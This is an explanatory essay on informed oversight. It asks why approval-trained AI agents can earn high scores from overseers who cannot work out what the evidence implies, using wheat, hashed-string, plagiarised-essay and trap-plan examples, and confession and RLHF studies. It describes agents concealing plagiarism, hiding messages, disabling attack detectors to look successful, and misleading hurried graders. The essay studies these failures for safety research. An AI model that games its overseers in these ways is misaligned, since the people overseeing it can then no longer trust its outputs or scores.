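# Overseers who have all the evidence but cannot work out what it implies

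## Why approval would be enough if the overseer could compute everything

Training on approval teaches an AI system tasks for which nobody can write down a measure of success. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a program tries actions and receives a number, the reward, for each one. An algorithm then adjusts the program to take highly rewarded actions more often. A chess program can take its reward from the rules of the game, one for a win and zero for a loss. No such rule exists for a good essay or sound medical advice, so developers have an overseer, who may be a person or another AI system, examine and score each output, and they use the score as the reward.

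The agent is the system being trained, and the approval score is the number it receives. The true objective, written U, is what the overseer wants from an output, whether or not anyone can measure it. For medical advice, U might be the patient's health ten years later.

Training pushes the agent towards approval, and towards U only to the extent that approval tracks U. Approval can diverge from U when the overseer cannot see something that matters. It can also diverge when the overseer sees everything, because the evidence can settle a question that the overseer lacks the time or skill to work out. It makes sense to start with an overseer without that limit, because a short argument from probability theory shows that its approval would be enough.

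### Scores as forecasts

An approval score usually has to be a forecast, because training cannot wait ten years to see what happens to the patient. The best forecast is the expected value of U, which the overseer finds by assigning a probability to each way the world might be and taking the probability-weighted average of U. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology*, most theorists of such probabilities accept two rules. First, the probabilities must be non-negative and sum to 1. Second, when evidence arrives, the reasoner sets the probability of every possibility that conflicts with it to zero and scales up the rest by a common factor until they sum to 1 again. The probabilities held before the evidence arrives are the prior, and the average of U under the rescaled probabilities is the conditional expectation of U given the evidence.

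Suppose an agent recommends either red or white wheat to a farmer, and U is the harvest in tonnes. The soil is sandy with probability 0.4 and clay with probability 0.6. Wet and dry seasons are equally likely on either soil. The overseer has a soil report that the agent has not seen, and neither knows whether the season will be wet or dry.

| Soil | Wheat | Harvest if wet | Harvest if dry | Expected harvest given the soil |
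|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sandy | Red | 10 | 2 | 6 |
| Sandy | White | 5 | 3 | 4 |
| Clay | Red | 8 | 0 | 4 |
| Clay | White | 6 | 4 | 5 |

An overseer who calculates correctly will use the last column as the approval score. The agent does not know the soil, so it can expect red wheat to earn 0.4 × 6 + 0.6 × 4 = 4.8, and white wheat 0.4 × 4 + 0.6 × 5 = 4.6. If the agent ignores the overseer and works out the expected harvest directly from the four combinations of soil and weather, it gets 4.8 and 4.6 again.

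The match follows from the law of iterated expectations: today's expectation equals the average of the expectations one might hold after learning more. Let *a* be an action, *g* the agent's evidence and *e* the overseer's evidence, which includes everything in *g*. Then

E[U(a) | g] = Σ P(e | g) · E[U(a) | e],

where the sum runs over every *e* that the overseer might turn out to have. The proof takes a few lines. Write E[U(a) | e] as the sum of P(w | e) · U(a, w) over the possible worlds *w* that fit *e*. After substitution, each world appears exactly once on the right-hand side, with weight P(e | g) · P(w | e). Because *e* includes *g*, that product is P(w | g). What remains is the sum of P(w | g) · U(a, w), and that is the left-hand side.

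The ideal expectation is E[U(a) | e] as a reasoner with unlimited computation would calculate it. If the approval score always equals the ideal expectation, the agent's expected score for each action equals its expected U for that action. The action with the highest expected approval is therefore also the action with the highest expected U.

This argument doesn't require the scores to be accurate in any single case. The score for red wheat misses the real harvest by 4 tonnes every season, in one direction or the other, and in a dry year white wheat does better on both soils. These misses are twenty times the 0.2 tonnes that separate the two varieties, but they don't change the choice because they cancel out within each score. An agent trained on the weighed harvest instead of the forecast would also settle on red wheat, but more slowly, because changes in the weather would obscure such a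 small difference for many seasons.

### Two perfect reasoners with different priors

The alignment researcher Paul Christiano built a model on this law in *Adequate oversight*, a February 2016 essay on how capable an overseer must be. In the model, the agent and the overseer are both perfect reasoners. Each one's evidence partitions the possible worlds into cells, and two worlds share a cell when the reasoner cannot tell them apart. The overseer has all the agent's evidence and perhaps more, so its partition is at least as fine, and each of the agent's cells is made up of one or more whole overseer cells. On the farm, the agent has a single cell containing all four worlds. The overseer has a sandy cell and a clay cell, each containing a wet world and a dry world.

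The two reasoners may start from different priors. Write P for the agent's and Q for the overseer's. The agent's expected score for an action is then

Σ P(e | g) · Σ Q(w | e) · U(a, w),

with the outer sum over the overseer's cells inside *g* and the inner sum over the worlds inside each cell. Collecting the factors in front of U gives every world a single weight, M(w) = P(e | g) · Q(w | e), where *e* is the overseer's cell that contains *w*. These weights are the mixed prior. The agent contributes the probability of each thing the overseer might observe. The overseer contributes the probabilities of whatever stays open after the observation. When P and Q agree, M reduces to P(w | g) and the earlier result returns.

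Suppose the overseer puts the chance of a wet season at 0.3, while the agent still puts it at 0.5. Red wheat now scores 4.4 on sand and 2.4 on clay, and white wheat scores 3.6 on sand and 4.6 on clay. Averaged over the agent's probabilities for the soil, red scores 3.2 and white scores 4.2, so the agent switches to white. Its choice combines its own view of the soil with the overseer's view of the weather.

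This result is fairly benign. The mixed weights are non-negative and sum to 1, so they are coherent probabilities, and the agent still chooses the best wheat for the harvest according to them. The farmer gains if the overseer is the better judge of weather, and loses 0.2 tonnes on average if the agent was right. Either way, the agent has not found a way to earn approval that is unrelated to wheat.

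### Knowing every consequence

The finer partition guarantees that the overseer has all the agent's evidence. But the argument depends mostly on what philosophers call logical omniscience, the easily overlooked assumption that a perfect reasoner knows every consequence of what it knows. Halpern and Pucella, in *Dealing With Logical Omniscience*, trace the assumption to the use of possible worlds. In such a model, a reasoner knows a statement when it holds in every world of the reasoner's cell. Anything that follows from the statement also holds in those worlds, so the reasoner knows that too, without taking any time to work it out. Using probabilities brings in the same assumption. A logical truth holds in every possibility, and the probabilities of all the possibilities sum to 1, so a coherent reasoner must be certain of it.

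No actual person reasons like this. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011), points out that someone can know the rules of chess without knowing whether White has a forced win. The rules determine the answer, but Aaronson estimates that perfect play on an ordinary board would take something like 10^60 steps. Whether White has a forced win is a logical fact, meaning that it follows from information a person already has but still takes computation to learn.

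A smaller example, which Aaronson takes from the philosopher Robert Stalnaker, shows how hard it is to say what someone knows when their computation is limited. Many people can check in their heads that 43 × 37 = 1591, since the product is (40 + 3)(40 − 3), or 1600 − 9. The same people get stuck when asked for the prime factors of 1591, although the two answers have the same content. Aaronson suggests thinking of knowledge as a stock of fast methods, each good for a whole family of questions. A person can have a fast method for multiplying and none for factoring. Much also depends on recognising which family a question belongs to. It seems hard to tell whether 432,150 is composite, for example, until one notices the final zero. Aaronson does not think this solves the problem of logical omniscience in general, but it is a realistic picture of an overseer, who has some methods and not others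 and may fail to notice that one of them applies.

Sometimes computation alone should change a reasoner's mind. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of Einstein, who worked out in 1915 that general relativity entailed a known anomaly in Mercury's orbit. Astronomers had had the data for at least fifty years. Einstein made no new observation, yet he rightly became more confident in the theory. The rule for updating on evidence doesn't cover this case, because it assumes a perfect reasoner, who would have seen the entailment as soon as the theory was stated.

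Defenders of the standard theory reply that an ideal can be worth striving for even if no one attains it, or that theorists can remove the idealisation step by step, as scientists do. Those replies justify using the ideal expectation as a benchmark, but they are less help to an overseer who has to produce a score now.

### A string that settles its own score

*Informed oversight*, a short wiki entry by jessicat (2016), illustrates this with a hash function. A hash function turns an input of any length into a string of fixed length; SHA-256, a common one, produces 256 bits. Computing the hash of an input is quick, but finding an input that produces a given, randomly chosen hash value is meant to be computationally infeasible. *Hash Functions*, a page from the US standards agency NIST, calls this property preimage resistance.

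In the example, the agent outputs a string *y*, and U is high if *y* is the hash of some input that begins with 111. The rest of the input has to be short, because there are so many long inputs that nearly every string would otherwise be the hash of one of them. If the rest is 128 bits, at most 2^128 of the 2^256 possible strings qualify, so a string picked at random has less than one chance in 10^38 of qualifying.

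The overseer sees *y*, which determines the answer, so no further observation would help. An overseer with unlimited computation would hash all 2^128 candidates and look for a match. A machine that tried a billion billion candidates a second would need about ten trillion years to try them all.

Suppose half the strings that reach the overseer are hashes of the right form and half are random, and U is 1 for a string that qualifies and 0 for one that does not. The ideal expectation of U is then always 1 or 0, but an overseer who cannot finish the search can do no better than answer 0.5 for every string. That answer assigns a probability of 0.5 to a logical fact, which the standard axioms do not allow. It is also useless as a reward, because good and bad strings score the same and the agent has no incentive to produce good ones. As jessicat notes, greater general intelligence does not help the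 overseer as long as the search stays out of reach.

A pseudorandom generator suits this argument better than a preimage-resistant function, because the overseer needs only a yes or a no and doesn't have to find the input. The generator stretches a short random seed into a much longer string, and by definition no efficient algorithm can distinguish its outputs from truly random strings, except by a negligible margin. If U depends on whether *y* came from such a generator, the claim becomes precise: any score between 0 and 1 that the overseer can compute efficiently will have almost the same average on good strings as on bad ones.

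The existence of generators of this kind is a standard assumption, and particular functions can fail. In December 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic announced that their researchers had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. A discovery like that changes what an overseer can feasibly compute.

Approval can still work when the overseer leaves much of the computation unfinished. The approval error is the approval score minus the ideal expectation, so the agent's expected score for an action is its expected U plus the approval error it expects. If the agent expects zero error for every action, the errors don't change its ranking of actions. This is what jessicat means by asking that the score be an "efficient estimate" of U relative to the agent. Errors do damage only if the agent can predict them from what it can compute. For example, an agent that has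 no idea which of its strings qualify can't predict the error, but an agent that produced a string by hashing an input knows that the overseer's 0.5 is too low.

### Evidence, priors and computation

Unfinished computation is one of three things that can pull a score away from the ideal, and the three call for different repairs. Let *f* stand for all the evidence that either party has, *e* for the part the overseer has, and *s* for the approval score. Let P now be a sound prior and Q the overseer's own, and write Q[U | e] for the expected value of U under Q given *e*. Then the approval error splits into

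s − P[U | f] = (s − Q[U | e]) + (Q[U | e] − P[U | e]) + (P[U | e] − P[U | f]).

The final bracket is the loss from missing evidence. Suppose the agent has seen a reliable forecast of a dry season and the overseer has not. Average approval is still 4.8 for red wheat and 4.6 for white wheat, but the expected harvests are now 0.8 and 3.6. The agent therefore gets more approval for recommending red wheat, which it knows is much worse advice. The overseer would need to see the forecast to correct this, because no amount of extra calculation would help.

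The middle bracket is the loss from a bad prior, such as an overseer's prior of 0.3 for a wet season when half of all seasons are wet. Bayesians disagree about whether a coherent prior can be bad. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, subjective Bayesians permit any coherent prior, while objective Bayesians also require it to be free from bias. On the subjective view, this bracket measures a disagreement in which neither side is at fault.

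The remaining error is the gap between the score and what the overseer's own prior and evidence imply. With the hashed string, this gap is the entire error, because both parties can see *y*, the prior of one half is correct, and the overseer lacks only the ten trillion years needed for the computation. This computational gap deserves separate treatment because showing the overseer more evidence, the usual advice for improving oversight, does not close it.

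### How computation can add information

Classical information theory seems to rule out a gap between having evidence and knowing what it implies. Shannon entropy, its basic quantity, is the average number of bits needed to describe the outcome of a random process, and a deterministic calculation can never increase it. Similarly, the data processing inequality says that the result of a calculation cannot carry more information about a third quantity than the input did. An overseer who has *y* would therefore learn nothing from a worked-out analysis of *y*.

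The theorems are correct, but as Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) argue in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, they describe an observer with unlimited computation. One of the paper's examples is AlphaZero, which reached superhuman strength at chess by playing against itself, given only the rules. The rules and the training algorithm fit in a short description, so by the classical measures, the megabytes of chess knowledge in the finished system contain almost no information. This is hard to believe, given how well the system plays.

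Their alternative begins with a time limit T. Consider every program that can assign probabilities to the data within that limit. Each has two costs, the length of the program itself and the expected number of bits needed to encode the data with its probabilities. Take the program P* with the smallest total,

|P*| + E[log 1/P*(X)].

The program's length is the epiplexity of the data, the structure that an observer with time T can extract. The number of bits needed to encode the data using that program is the time-bounded entropy, the part that still looks random to that observer. Both quantities depend on T, so data that looks random to one observer can have structure that another can extract.

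The difference can be very large for pseudorandom generators. If a generator stretches a seed of *k* bits into *n* bits, the Shannon entropy of the output is at most *k*. Finzi and colleagues prove that, for an observer restricted to efficient algorithms, the time-bounded entropy is close to *n*, while the epiplexity stays close to a constant. As a rough illustration, if a 256-bit seed produces a million-bit output, an unlimited observer faces 256 bits of uncertainty. A limited observer faces about a million bits and has hardly any pattern to learn, even though a deterministic calculation produced nearly all of that apparent randomness.

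The same reasoning explains the case of the overseer and the hashed string. An unlimited overseer gains nothing from being given the short input from which the agent made *y*, because it has already found that input. A limited overseer given the input computes one hash, sees that it matches, and can then raise the score from 0.5 to 1.

Some unfinished computations are easier to make progress on than a hash. Finzi and colleagues trained language models to predict the behaviour of cellular automata, which are rows of on-off cells that change step by step according to a fixed rule about each cell and its two neighbours. The models saw the starting row of 64 cells and had to give the row after 48 steps. The starting row determines the answer, so every error was computational. Under rule 15, which produces periodic patterns, the models soon predicted almost perfectly. Under rule 30, which is chaotic,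 they made no progress. Under rule 54, which mixes regular and irregular behaviour, they kept improving slowly with more computation.

By analogy, how much an extra hour helps an overseer can vary greatly with the question. On a question like rule 54, more time brings the score somewhat closer to the ideal expectation, but on one like rule 30, the score stays at the base rate unless the overseer can do the whole calculation or somebody supplies a shortcut.

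## A plagiarised essay: when the agent has worked out something the overseer has not

In March 2016, a month after *Adequate oversight*, Christiano described a case in which the overseer is smarter than the agent and has access to the same material, yet cannot score the agent's work correctly. He called this the informed oversight problem and illustrated it with plagiarism.

An agent with access to a large library is asked to write an original essay. It takes an old essay from the library and changes the wording and the order of the points until a text search would not find the source. The overseer cares about originality and can use the same library. But the agent needed only one source to copy from, while the overseer would have to compare the essay with everything in the library to be sure it is original. If the library holds a million books, an overseer who reads a thousand times faster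 than the agent can read only a thousandth of them in the time the agent takes to read one.

Whether the essay closely follows a book in the library is a logical fact, because it can be worked out from the two texts. If both had only the finished essay, the overseer would probably be better than the agent at finding the source. But the agent already knows the source, because it wrote the essay from it. As with the hashed string, the overseer lacks only a short hint, here the title of one book.

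*Using Machine Learning to Address AI Risk* (2017), a talk from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, adds that an agent well below human level could have the same advantage. For example, it might hide a message in a story. The time needed to hide a message may grow only moderately with the size of the problem, while the time needed to detect one grows exponentially.

This difficulty is easy to confuse with a lack of evidence. *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (2026) gives an example of missing evidence, in which a chief executive with no technical training supervises a coding agent that proposes to rewrite a login module. The agent has inspected the code, which the executive cannot do, and has found a hidden bug that the rewrite will expose. A supervisor who could read the code might find the bug too. The essay's overseer already has the whole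 library, so more access would not help.

### A lookup table in place of the library

Christiano also reduced the problem to a query model, which counts only the number of entries looked up in a table. The table, O, assigns a random string to every string and is too large for anyone to read in full. The agent receives a string *x* and has to find a string *y* such that O(y) begins with *x*. Because the entries are random, the agent can only try one string after another. If *x* is 20 bits long, about one string in a million works, so the agent needs about a million lookups to find an answer that the overseer can check with one.

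The equivalent of plagiarism is to submit a *y* that equals O(zxx) for some string *z*, where *zxx* is *z* followed by two copies of *x*. Suppose U is 1 for an honest answer and −1 for a plagiarised one. To cheat, the agent picks a *z*, looks up O(zxx), uses the result as *y*, and then looks up O(y). If O(y) begins with *x*, then *y* passes the overseer's check. If not, the agent tries another *z*. Each attempt takes two lookups instead of one, so cheating takes about two million lookups.

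To catch the agent, the overseer would have to find *z*. Suppose *z* is 100 bits long and *y* is 200 bits long, so that an honest answer would almost never have the forbidden form by accident. An overseer with a million times as many lookups as the agent could try about 2^41 of the 2^100 possible values of *z*, which gives it about a 2 in 10^18 chance of finding the right one. The overseer therefore has to give honest and dishonest answers the same score.

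Cheating takes slightly more effort than honesty in this model, so an agent trained on approval alone might not bother, but the score gives it no other reason to avoid cheating. In the library, reworking an essay is easier than writing one, so the difference in effort favours plagiarism.

### The condition that approval has to meet

No real overseer can make the approval score equal the ideal expectation for every output, but it is enough that the agent cannot predict the errors. A little notation makes this condition exact.

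Write E_A for the agent's expectation, given everything it has worked out by the time it submits, including how it produced the output. Let s(a) be the approval score for an action *a*. An agent trained on approval will tend to choose the action with the highest E_A[s(a)]. The overseer would like the one with the highest E_A[U(a)], which is the best the agent can do with what it knows. The two choices coincide if

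E_A[s(a)] = E_A[U(a)] for every action *a* that the agent could take.

If the agent's forecasts are consistent with one another, this is equivalent to requiring E_A[approval error] = 0. The score can be far from the ideal expectation on every essay, as long as the agent cannot predict whether the score will be too high or too low.

Suppose an overseer marks essays 0.2 too high on half of days and 0.2 too low on the other half, and the agent doesn't know which kind of day it is. The expected error is zero for every essay, so the agent still does best by writing the best essay it can. If the overseer instead adds 0.2 to any essay with a Latin quotation, the agent can raise its score without improving the essay. The errors are the same size in both cases, but the agent can learn to exploit only the Latin bonus, because it can predict which essays will receive it.

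Small predictable errors do limited damage. Suppose the agent's expected error is never more than δ in either direction. Let *a* be the action with the highest expected score and *b* the one with the highest expected U. Then

E_A[U(a)] ≥ E_A[s(a)] − δ ≥ E_A[s(b)] − δ ≥ E_A[U(b)] − 2δ.

The agent's choice is therefore at most 2δ worse than the best one. If the predictable error never exceeds 0.05, the loss is at most 0.10. The bound on the error has to hold for every available action, including those the agent has never taken, because training tends to steer the agent towards actions with large positive errors.

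The word "efficient" in jessicat's version of the condition comes from Arbital's *Epistemic and instrumental efficiency*, which calls an estimator efficient relative to you if you cannot predict a directional bias in its estimates. The standard comparison is a heavily traded stock market, where prices are often wrong but hardly anyone can reliably predict the correction. A commenter on Arbital argues that a superintelligence would be efficient at everything, because it would correct any bias it knew of and would predict its own errors better than humans could. The plagiarism example casts doubt on the second premise. The overseer may be better than the agent at almost everything, but the agent is better at predicting the overseer's error on this particular essay.

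In *Towards formalizing universality*, Christiano later proposed a more formal standard for when one set of beliefs is better informed than another. He imagines an outside observer who can learn facts about both sets. One set dominates the other if, whatever the observer learns about them, the observer expects each quantity to have the value that the dominant set gives it. The standard doesn't require the dominant set to be more accurate about everything, because even learning a true fact moves some beliefs in the wrong direction. In the plagiarism example, the overseer's beliefs do not dominate the agent's. If the overseer thinks the essay is probably original and the agent's beliefs imply that it is a copy, an observer who learns both will agree with the agent.

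### Plans that look worth 0.90

An overseer can be right on average and still fail the condition. Suppose an overseer cannot tell apart plans of a certain kind, of which 95% are worth 1 and 5% are traps worth −1. It gives each plan a score of 0.90, which is calibrated because the plans' average value is 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.90.

Christiano later gave an example of what a trap might be. An agent defends a computer network, and the owner rewards it when there seems to have been no attack. A good plan earns the reward by keeping attackers out, while a trap earns it by disabling the mechanism that would have detected them.

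Now suppose the agent can attempt either kind of plan, and traps are easier to produce. Attempts at a good plan yield a plan worth submitting 60% of the time, and attempts at a trap do so 90% of the time. A failed attempt gets 0 approval and has 0 value. Attempts at good plans then average 0.54 in approval, and attempts at traps average 0.81. Training shifts the agent towards traps, and the plans that reach the overseer change as follows.

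| Share of traps among submitted plans | Approval score | Average U | Average approval error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0 |
| 50% | 0.90 | 0 | 0.90 |
| 100% | 0.90 | −1 | 1.90 |

If every plan submitted at the end of training is a trap, each still scores 0.90 but is worth −1. An overseer who tracked only average approval per attempt would see it rise from about 0.54 to 0.81 and might conclude that training was going well. The overseer's score was calibrated for the original mixture of plans. Training on that score changed the mixture, not the overseer's ability to judge plans.

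This can happen even if no agent sets out to deceive. Suppose an overseer scores a thousand plans and keeps the one with the highest score. Most are worth 0.8 and score 0.8, but about one in a hundred is worth 0.5 and scores 0.9 because of some quirk in the overseer's judgement. The average error over all the plans is only 0.004, but the overseer will almost certainly end up with an overrated plan, worth 0.5 instead of 0.8. Choosing the highest score picks out the overseer's errors, even though nobody could have predicted which plans would be overrated. If the quirk is stable, repeated training will also teach the agent to produce more plans that trigger it.

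The requirement that errors be unpredictable to the agent therefore also has to cover the training process. *Towards formalizing universality* acknowledges that someone who selects among a large number of computations may find one that tricks the overseer. It proposes comparing the overseer with the whole process, including the selection. That is the right comparison, but it makes the standard much harder to meet, because the overseer has to keep up with everything a long search could find.

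An agent that cannot recognise traps is much less dangerous. Suppose nothing the agent can compute, and nothing training can select for, distinguishes the traps from the good plans. Each plan is then worth 0.90 as far as the agent can tell, which matches the score, and the share of traps stays at 5%. Those traps still do harm, but the agent isn't steering towards them. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) likewise notes that informed oversight would not address harmful side effects that the AI system did not know about, such as an unexpectedly destructive property of a new compound it had designed.

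The overseer can also protect itself by expecting traps. If it knows that the agent now submits only traps, the correct score for any plan of this kind is −1. But good plans look the same, so they score −1 too, and the agent has no incentive to go back to making them. Suppose the overseer instead uses its own plan, which it fully understands and which is worth 0.30. It avoids a loss of 1 but gives up a plan worth 1 that the agent knew how to make.

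The suspicious overseer ends up with 0.30 where it could have had 1, because the agent's knowledge goes unused. The trusting overseer ends up with −1, which is worse than having no agent at all, because training has taught the agent to use its knowledge against the overseer. A developer who can accept a less useful system can always choose suspicion. Competition makes that choice harder, since a less cautious rival can use actions that work for reasons nobody has yet understood.

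### Making the agent show its work

The obvious remedy is to give the overseer whatever the agent has worked out. Sometimes developers can read it directly from the agent's computation. If an image-making system looks up a painting while it draws, they can show the overseer that painting. They will have more trouble if the system memorised the painting during training, because the copy is spread across millions of numerical weights. As jessicat notes, reading what an agent has worked out requires some understanding of how that agent is built, and a method that worked for many designs would be better.

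The alternative is to train the agent to submit a report along with its work. This works well when the report can only help the agent. jessicat gives the example of an agent that fills in part of a Sudoku grid. U is high if the entries belong to some full solution. The overseer may be unable to tell whether they do, even if it can find a different solution itself. But the agent can raise its score by showing the full solution.

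A picture of a cat is harder to deal with if U is high only when the picture contains no hidden message. An agent that has hidden a message could prove it by revealing how to decode it, but an honest agent has no short proof that its picture contains nothing. A comment on jessicat's entry identifies the real difficulty as getting the agent to provide arguments against its own work. The plagiarised essay and the O(zxx) answer raise the same difficulty, because the title of the source or the value of *z* would prove the agent's guilt, and the agent has an incentive to leave it out.

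Christiano considered rewarding the agent for informativeness as well as approval. The three options below show why this fails. In them, the reward is approval plus a weight λ times how far the report moves the overseer's score. For simplicity, we assume that no report can prove that a good plan is good.

| Submission | Score after the report | Informativeness | Total reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good plan | 0.90 | 0 | 0.90 |
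| Trap, with a report that conceals it | 0.90 | 0 | 0.90 |
| Trap, with a report that exposes it | −1 | 1.90 | −1 + 1.90λ |

If λ is less than 1, the agent gets more reward for concealing the trap than for exposing it, so it conceals it. If λ is greater than 1, an exposed trap gets more reward than a good plan, so the agent produces traps in order to expose them. At exactly 1, all three options get the same reward, and the agent will favour whichever is easiest to produce. The severity of the trap doesn't change this threshold, because exposing a trap always lowers the agent's score and adds a reward of λ times the drop.

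Making the weight too small is worse than making it too large. With a small weight, the overseer approves traps and suffers the harm. With a large weight, the overseer learns about the traps and can refuse to carry them out, but the agent spends its effort on bad plans with interesting explanations and does little useful work.

William Saunders, in *Informed Oversight through Generalizing Explanations*, proposed that the overseer score each action before reading the report on it, but in light of all earlier reports. Only new information would earn the bonus. The first time the agent submits a kind of trap and exposes it, it earns 0.90 plus the bonus. After that, the overseer recognises the trap, scores it at −1 and gives no bonus for the explanation. The agent has no reason to save the trap for later, because training treats each action as a separate episode.

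The proposal depends on explanations that generalise. If the agent reveals only that one essay copies one book, the overseer is no better prepared for the other 999,999 essays. A report describing a general method of disguising sources would be more useful. Saunders acknowledges that the proposal does nothing about deceptive actions that the agent cannot explain in a general way. The agent may also learn to carry out a trick long before it learns to explain it, and it would be misaligned in the meantime. Training would also be slow, because the agent is rewarded only once for each kind of explanation.

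OpenAI has since tried a related separation of rewards on language models. *How confessions can keep language models honest* (OpenAI, 2025) describes an early version, in which models learn to report when they have broken instructions or taken unintended shortcuts. After its main answer, the model writes a confession, which earns reward only for honesty. Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why We Are Excited About Confessions*, compare this to an anonymous tip line. They explain, in a passage quoted by Willison (2026), that a model that misbehaved can collect the reward for turning itself in and still keep the reward for its original answer.

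Rewarding honesty, unlike rewarding informativeness, gives the agent no reason to misbehave just to have something to admit, because a truthful report that there is nothing to confess gets the same reward as a truthful admission. But the overseer still has to judge whether a report is honest. It can check an admission of plagiarism by opening one book, while checking a denial would mean comparing the essay with all one million books. If the overseer gives full reward to denials it cannot check, a plagiarist can safely deny everything, but if it gives them less, the agent again has a reason to misbehave so that it can confess.

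Barak and colleagues argue that models are less likely to game the honesty reward than the task reward. There is some evidence for this in OpenAI's tests, where confessions missed few cases of misbehaviour, according to *Split Personality Training* (2026). But researchers can count the misses only if they have another way of knowing when the model misbehaved, so such tests are weaker evidence about facts that no grader could have found. Confessions also leave the incentive to misbehave in place, since the model keeps its original reward. *Split Personality Training* adds that training the same weights for honesty and for ordinary work could make the model worse at the work. Its method instead trains the honest reporter in a small add-on that is switched off while the model writes its main answer.

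Another option is to do without the agent's cooperation. Saunders's *Improbable Oversight, An Attempt at Informed Oversight* starts from Jeremy Bentham's principle that a punishment should be larger when it is less certain. The overseer compares each essay with a few books chosen at random. If it finds plagiarism, it imposes a penalty inversely proportional to the chance of detection. If it checks ten books out of a million, it has one chance in 100,000 of catching a copied essay. If that essay would otherwise score 0.90, the penalty has to be about 90,000 to cancel the average gain from copying.

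The same trick works in theory in the query model, where the overseer guesses a single *z*. The penalty would have to be about 10^30, and in practice the agent would never receive it. An agent that learns only from the rewards it receives would therefore learn nothing from the penalty, so Saunders has to assume that the agent can correctly model the reward scheme. An agent that understood the scheme might become too cautious. For example, it might write about an obscure blog post instead of Shakespeare, because there are so many books on Shakespeare that its essay could resemble one by accident. It would also prefer actions whose faults, if any, would be hard to detect.

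### Wei Dai's doubts

In comments on Christiano's posts, the computer engineer Wei Dai asked why original art mattered so much, and why the overseer couldn't give a low score to anything it did not understand. Christiano replied that some actions work well for reasons that are very hard to discover. An overseer that rejects them all can never benefit from them, and by the time the overseer can understand them, the agent will have found even more sophisticated ones.

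Wei Dai then suggested that the overseer could approve an action because it had worked in the past, without knowing why. Christiano thought this brought the danger back, because the agent may know that the action only appeared to work. He said much of the confusion came from switching between two arguments. The first is that a strict overseer makes the agent uncompetitive, and the second is that the obvious way to make it competitive again may make it unsafe. In the trap example, the first corresponds to the lost value and the second to the harm.

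Wei Dai also asked whether an overseer would do any better by making the decisions itself. Christiano thought it usually would, because someone who works out a sophisticated plan understands why it works, unless they found it by luck or by a very powerful search. Wei Dai gave the example of someone protecting a network with an imperfect attack detector. They try many defences, one of which happens to fool the detector, and then use that one more often because it seems to work. The detector is fooled even though there is no deceptive agent and no one knows anything that the overseer does not. Christiano had already conceded that people cannot do without reasoning from past success in this way, and that it brings the same risks.

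In another thread, Wei Dai described an agent whose thoughts have nothing to do with fooling the overseer but happen to trigger a flaw in the overseer's judgement. Training reinforces those thoughts because they earn a high score. The agent could report its reasoning with complete honesty and the overseer would still learn nothing about the flaw, because training, not the agent's reasoning, selected the thoughts that trigger it. The condition on predictable errors covers this case if whatever training can select for counts as predictable. Reports and confessions do not cover it, since they can reveal only what the agent has worked out. On this point Wei Dai's objection seems right, and an overseer needs some separate protection against flaws in its own judgement.

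Wei Dai still wondered whether informed oversight was just another name for transparency, the study of what happens inside AI systems, or for the work of preventing rare catastrophic failures. Christiano defined informed oversight as the ability to work out everything the agent knows about how good a proposed action is. Developers need this ability to set rewards correctly and to recognise unacceptable behaviour when they search for it. Transparency research might supply the method, but it also has other goals.

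Wei Dai asked whether this definition would require an overseer to reverse engineer the whole agent. Christiano answered that the overseer needs to know only the facts that the agent knows. He gave the example of linear regression, which fits a straight-line formula to data. Running a regression is far easier than choosing the coefficients by hand, yet the finished formula probably contains no knowledge that the person who ran it lacks.

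## Human graders who have the text but little time

People who grade answers about a long document have the text that shows which answer is right, but they don't have enough time to read it.

*QuALITY* (Pang, Parrish and colleagues, 2021) measured how much a time limit lowers accuracy when the evidence stays the same. Its dataset contains 6,737 multiple-choice questions about stories and articles that average nearly 4,000 words. Annotators from a single pool of 45 answered the questions with and without a time limit. Timed annotators read the question and its four options, then had 40 seconds with the passage and five more to answer. That was long enough to skim or search for a keyword. They chose the right option 48.2% of the time, where guessing would give 25%. Without a time limit, annotators read the whole passage and agreed with the accepted answer 91.2% of the time.

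The accepted answer was a majority vote that included the untimed annotators, which slightly inflates their 91.2% accuracy. But when three new annotators answered a sample of 367 questions, their majority vote was right 93.5% of the time. The passage was available in both conditions, so the 43-point drop in timed accuracy comes almost entirely from annotators not finishing the reading. Timed accuracy rose with practice, from 39.5% in the first round to 58.4% in the last, probably because the annotators found better ways to search.

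Such errors do limited damage as long as neither the agent nor the training process can find a pattern in them. It is harder to establish whether ordinary training does find one.

### Training agents that hurried people will grade

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) investigated this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, is the usual way of training language models on human approval. Training needs far more scores than people can supply, so developers collect some human judgements and train a second network, the reward model, to predict them. They then train the language model on those predictions.

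In the reading task, the agent answered QuALITY questions, each of which Wen and colleagues had reduced to two options, the right answer and the most tempting wrong one. The agent chose an option and wrote an argument for it, and U was 1 if the choice was right and 0 if not. The 35 graders were mostly teachers, writers, editors and students. They saw the question, the passage and the agent's argument, and had three minutes to decide which answer was correct. Reading the whole passage in that time would have required a speed of about 1,300 words a minute, several times the normal speed.

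In the programming task, the agent wrote Python programs to solve puzzles from APPS, a collection with an average of 34 tests per puzzle. U was 1 if the program passed every test. Ten students of computer science or electronic engineering had ten minutes to judge each program and could run it on tests of their own.

For each task, the graders judged outputs that the agent had produced on 250 questions before and after training, without knowing which version had produced them. They earned more for correct verdicts. Wen and colleagues used two reward models for the reading task. They trained a task-specific one on human judgements of answers to this kind of question and a general one on votes from Chatbot Arena, a public site where people put a question to two unnamed models and pick the better reply.

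| | Reading, task-specific reward | Reading, general reward | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in approval | +6.0 points | +9.4 points | +14.3 points |
| Graders' error rate, before and after | 42.9%, 58.5% | 40.8%, 48.2% | 31.3%, 45.7% |
| False positive rate, before and after | 41.0%, 65.1% | 46.7%, 70.2% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

The false positive rate is the share of wrong outputs that graders approved. Wen and colleagues calculated it only on questions that both versions of the agent got wrong, to compare them on the same questions. Correctness hardly changed in any of the three settings. Approval rose but U did not, so the average approval error grew.

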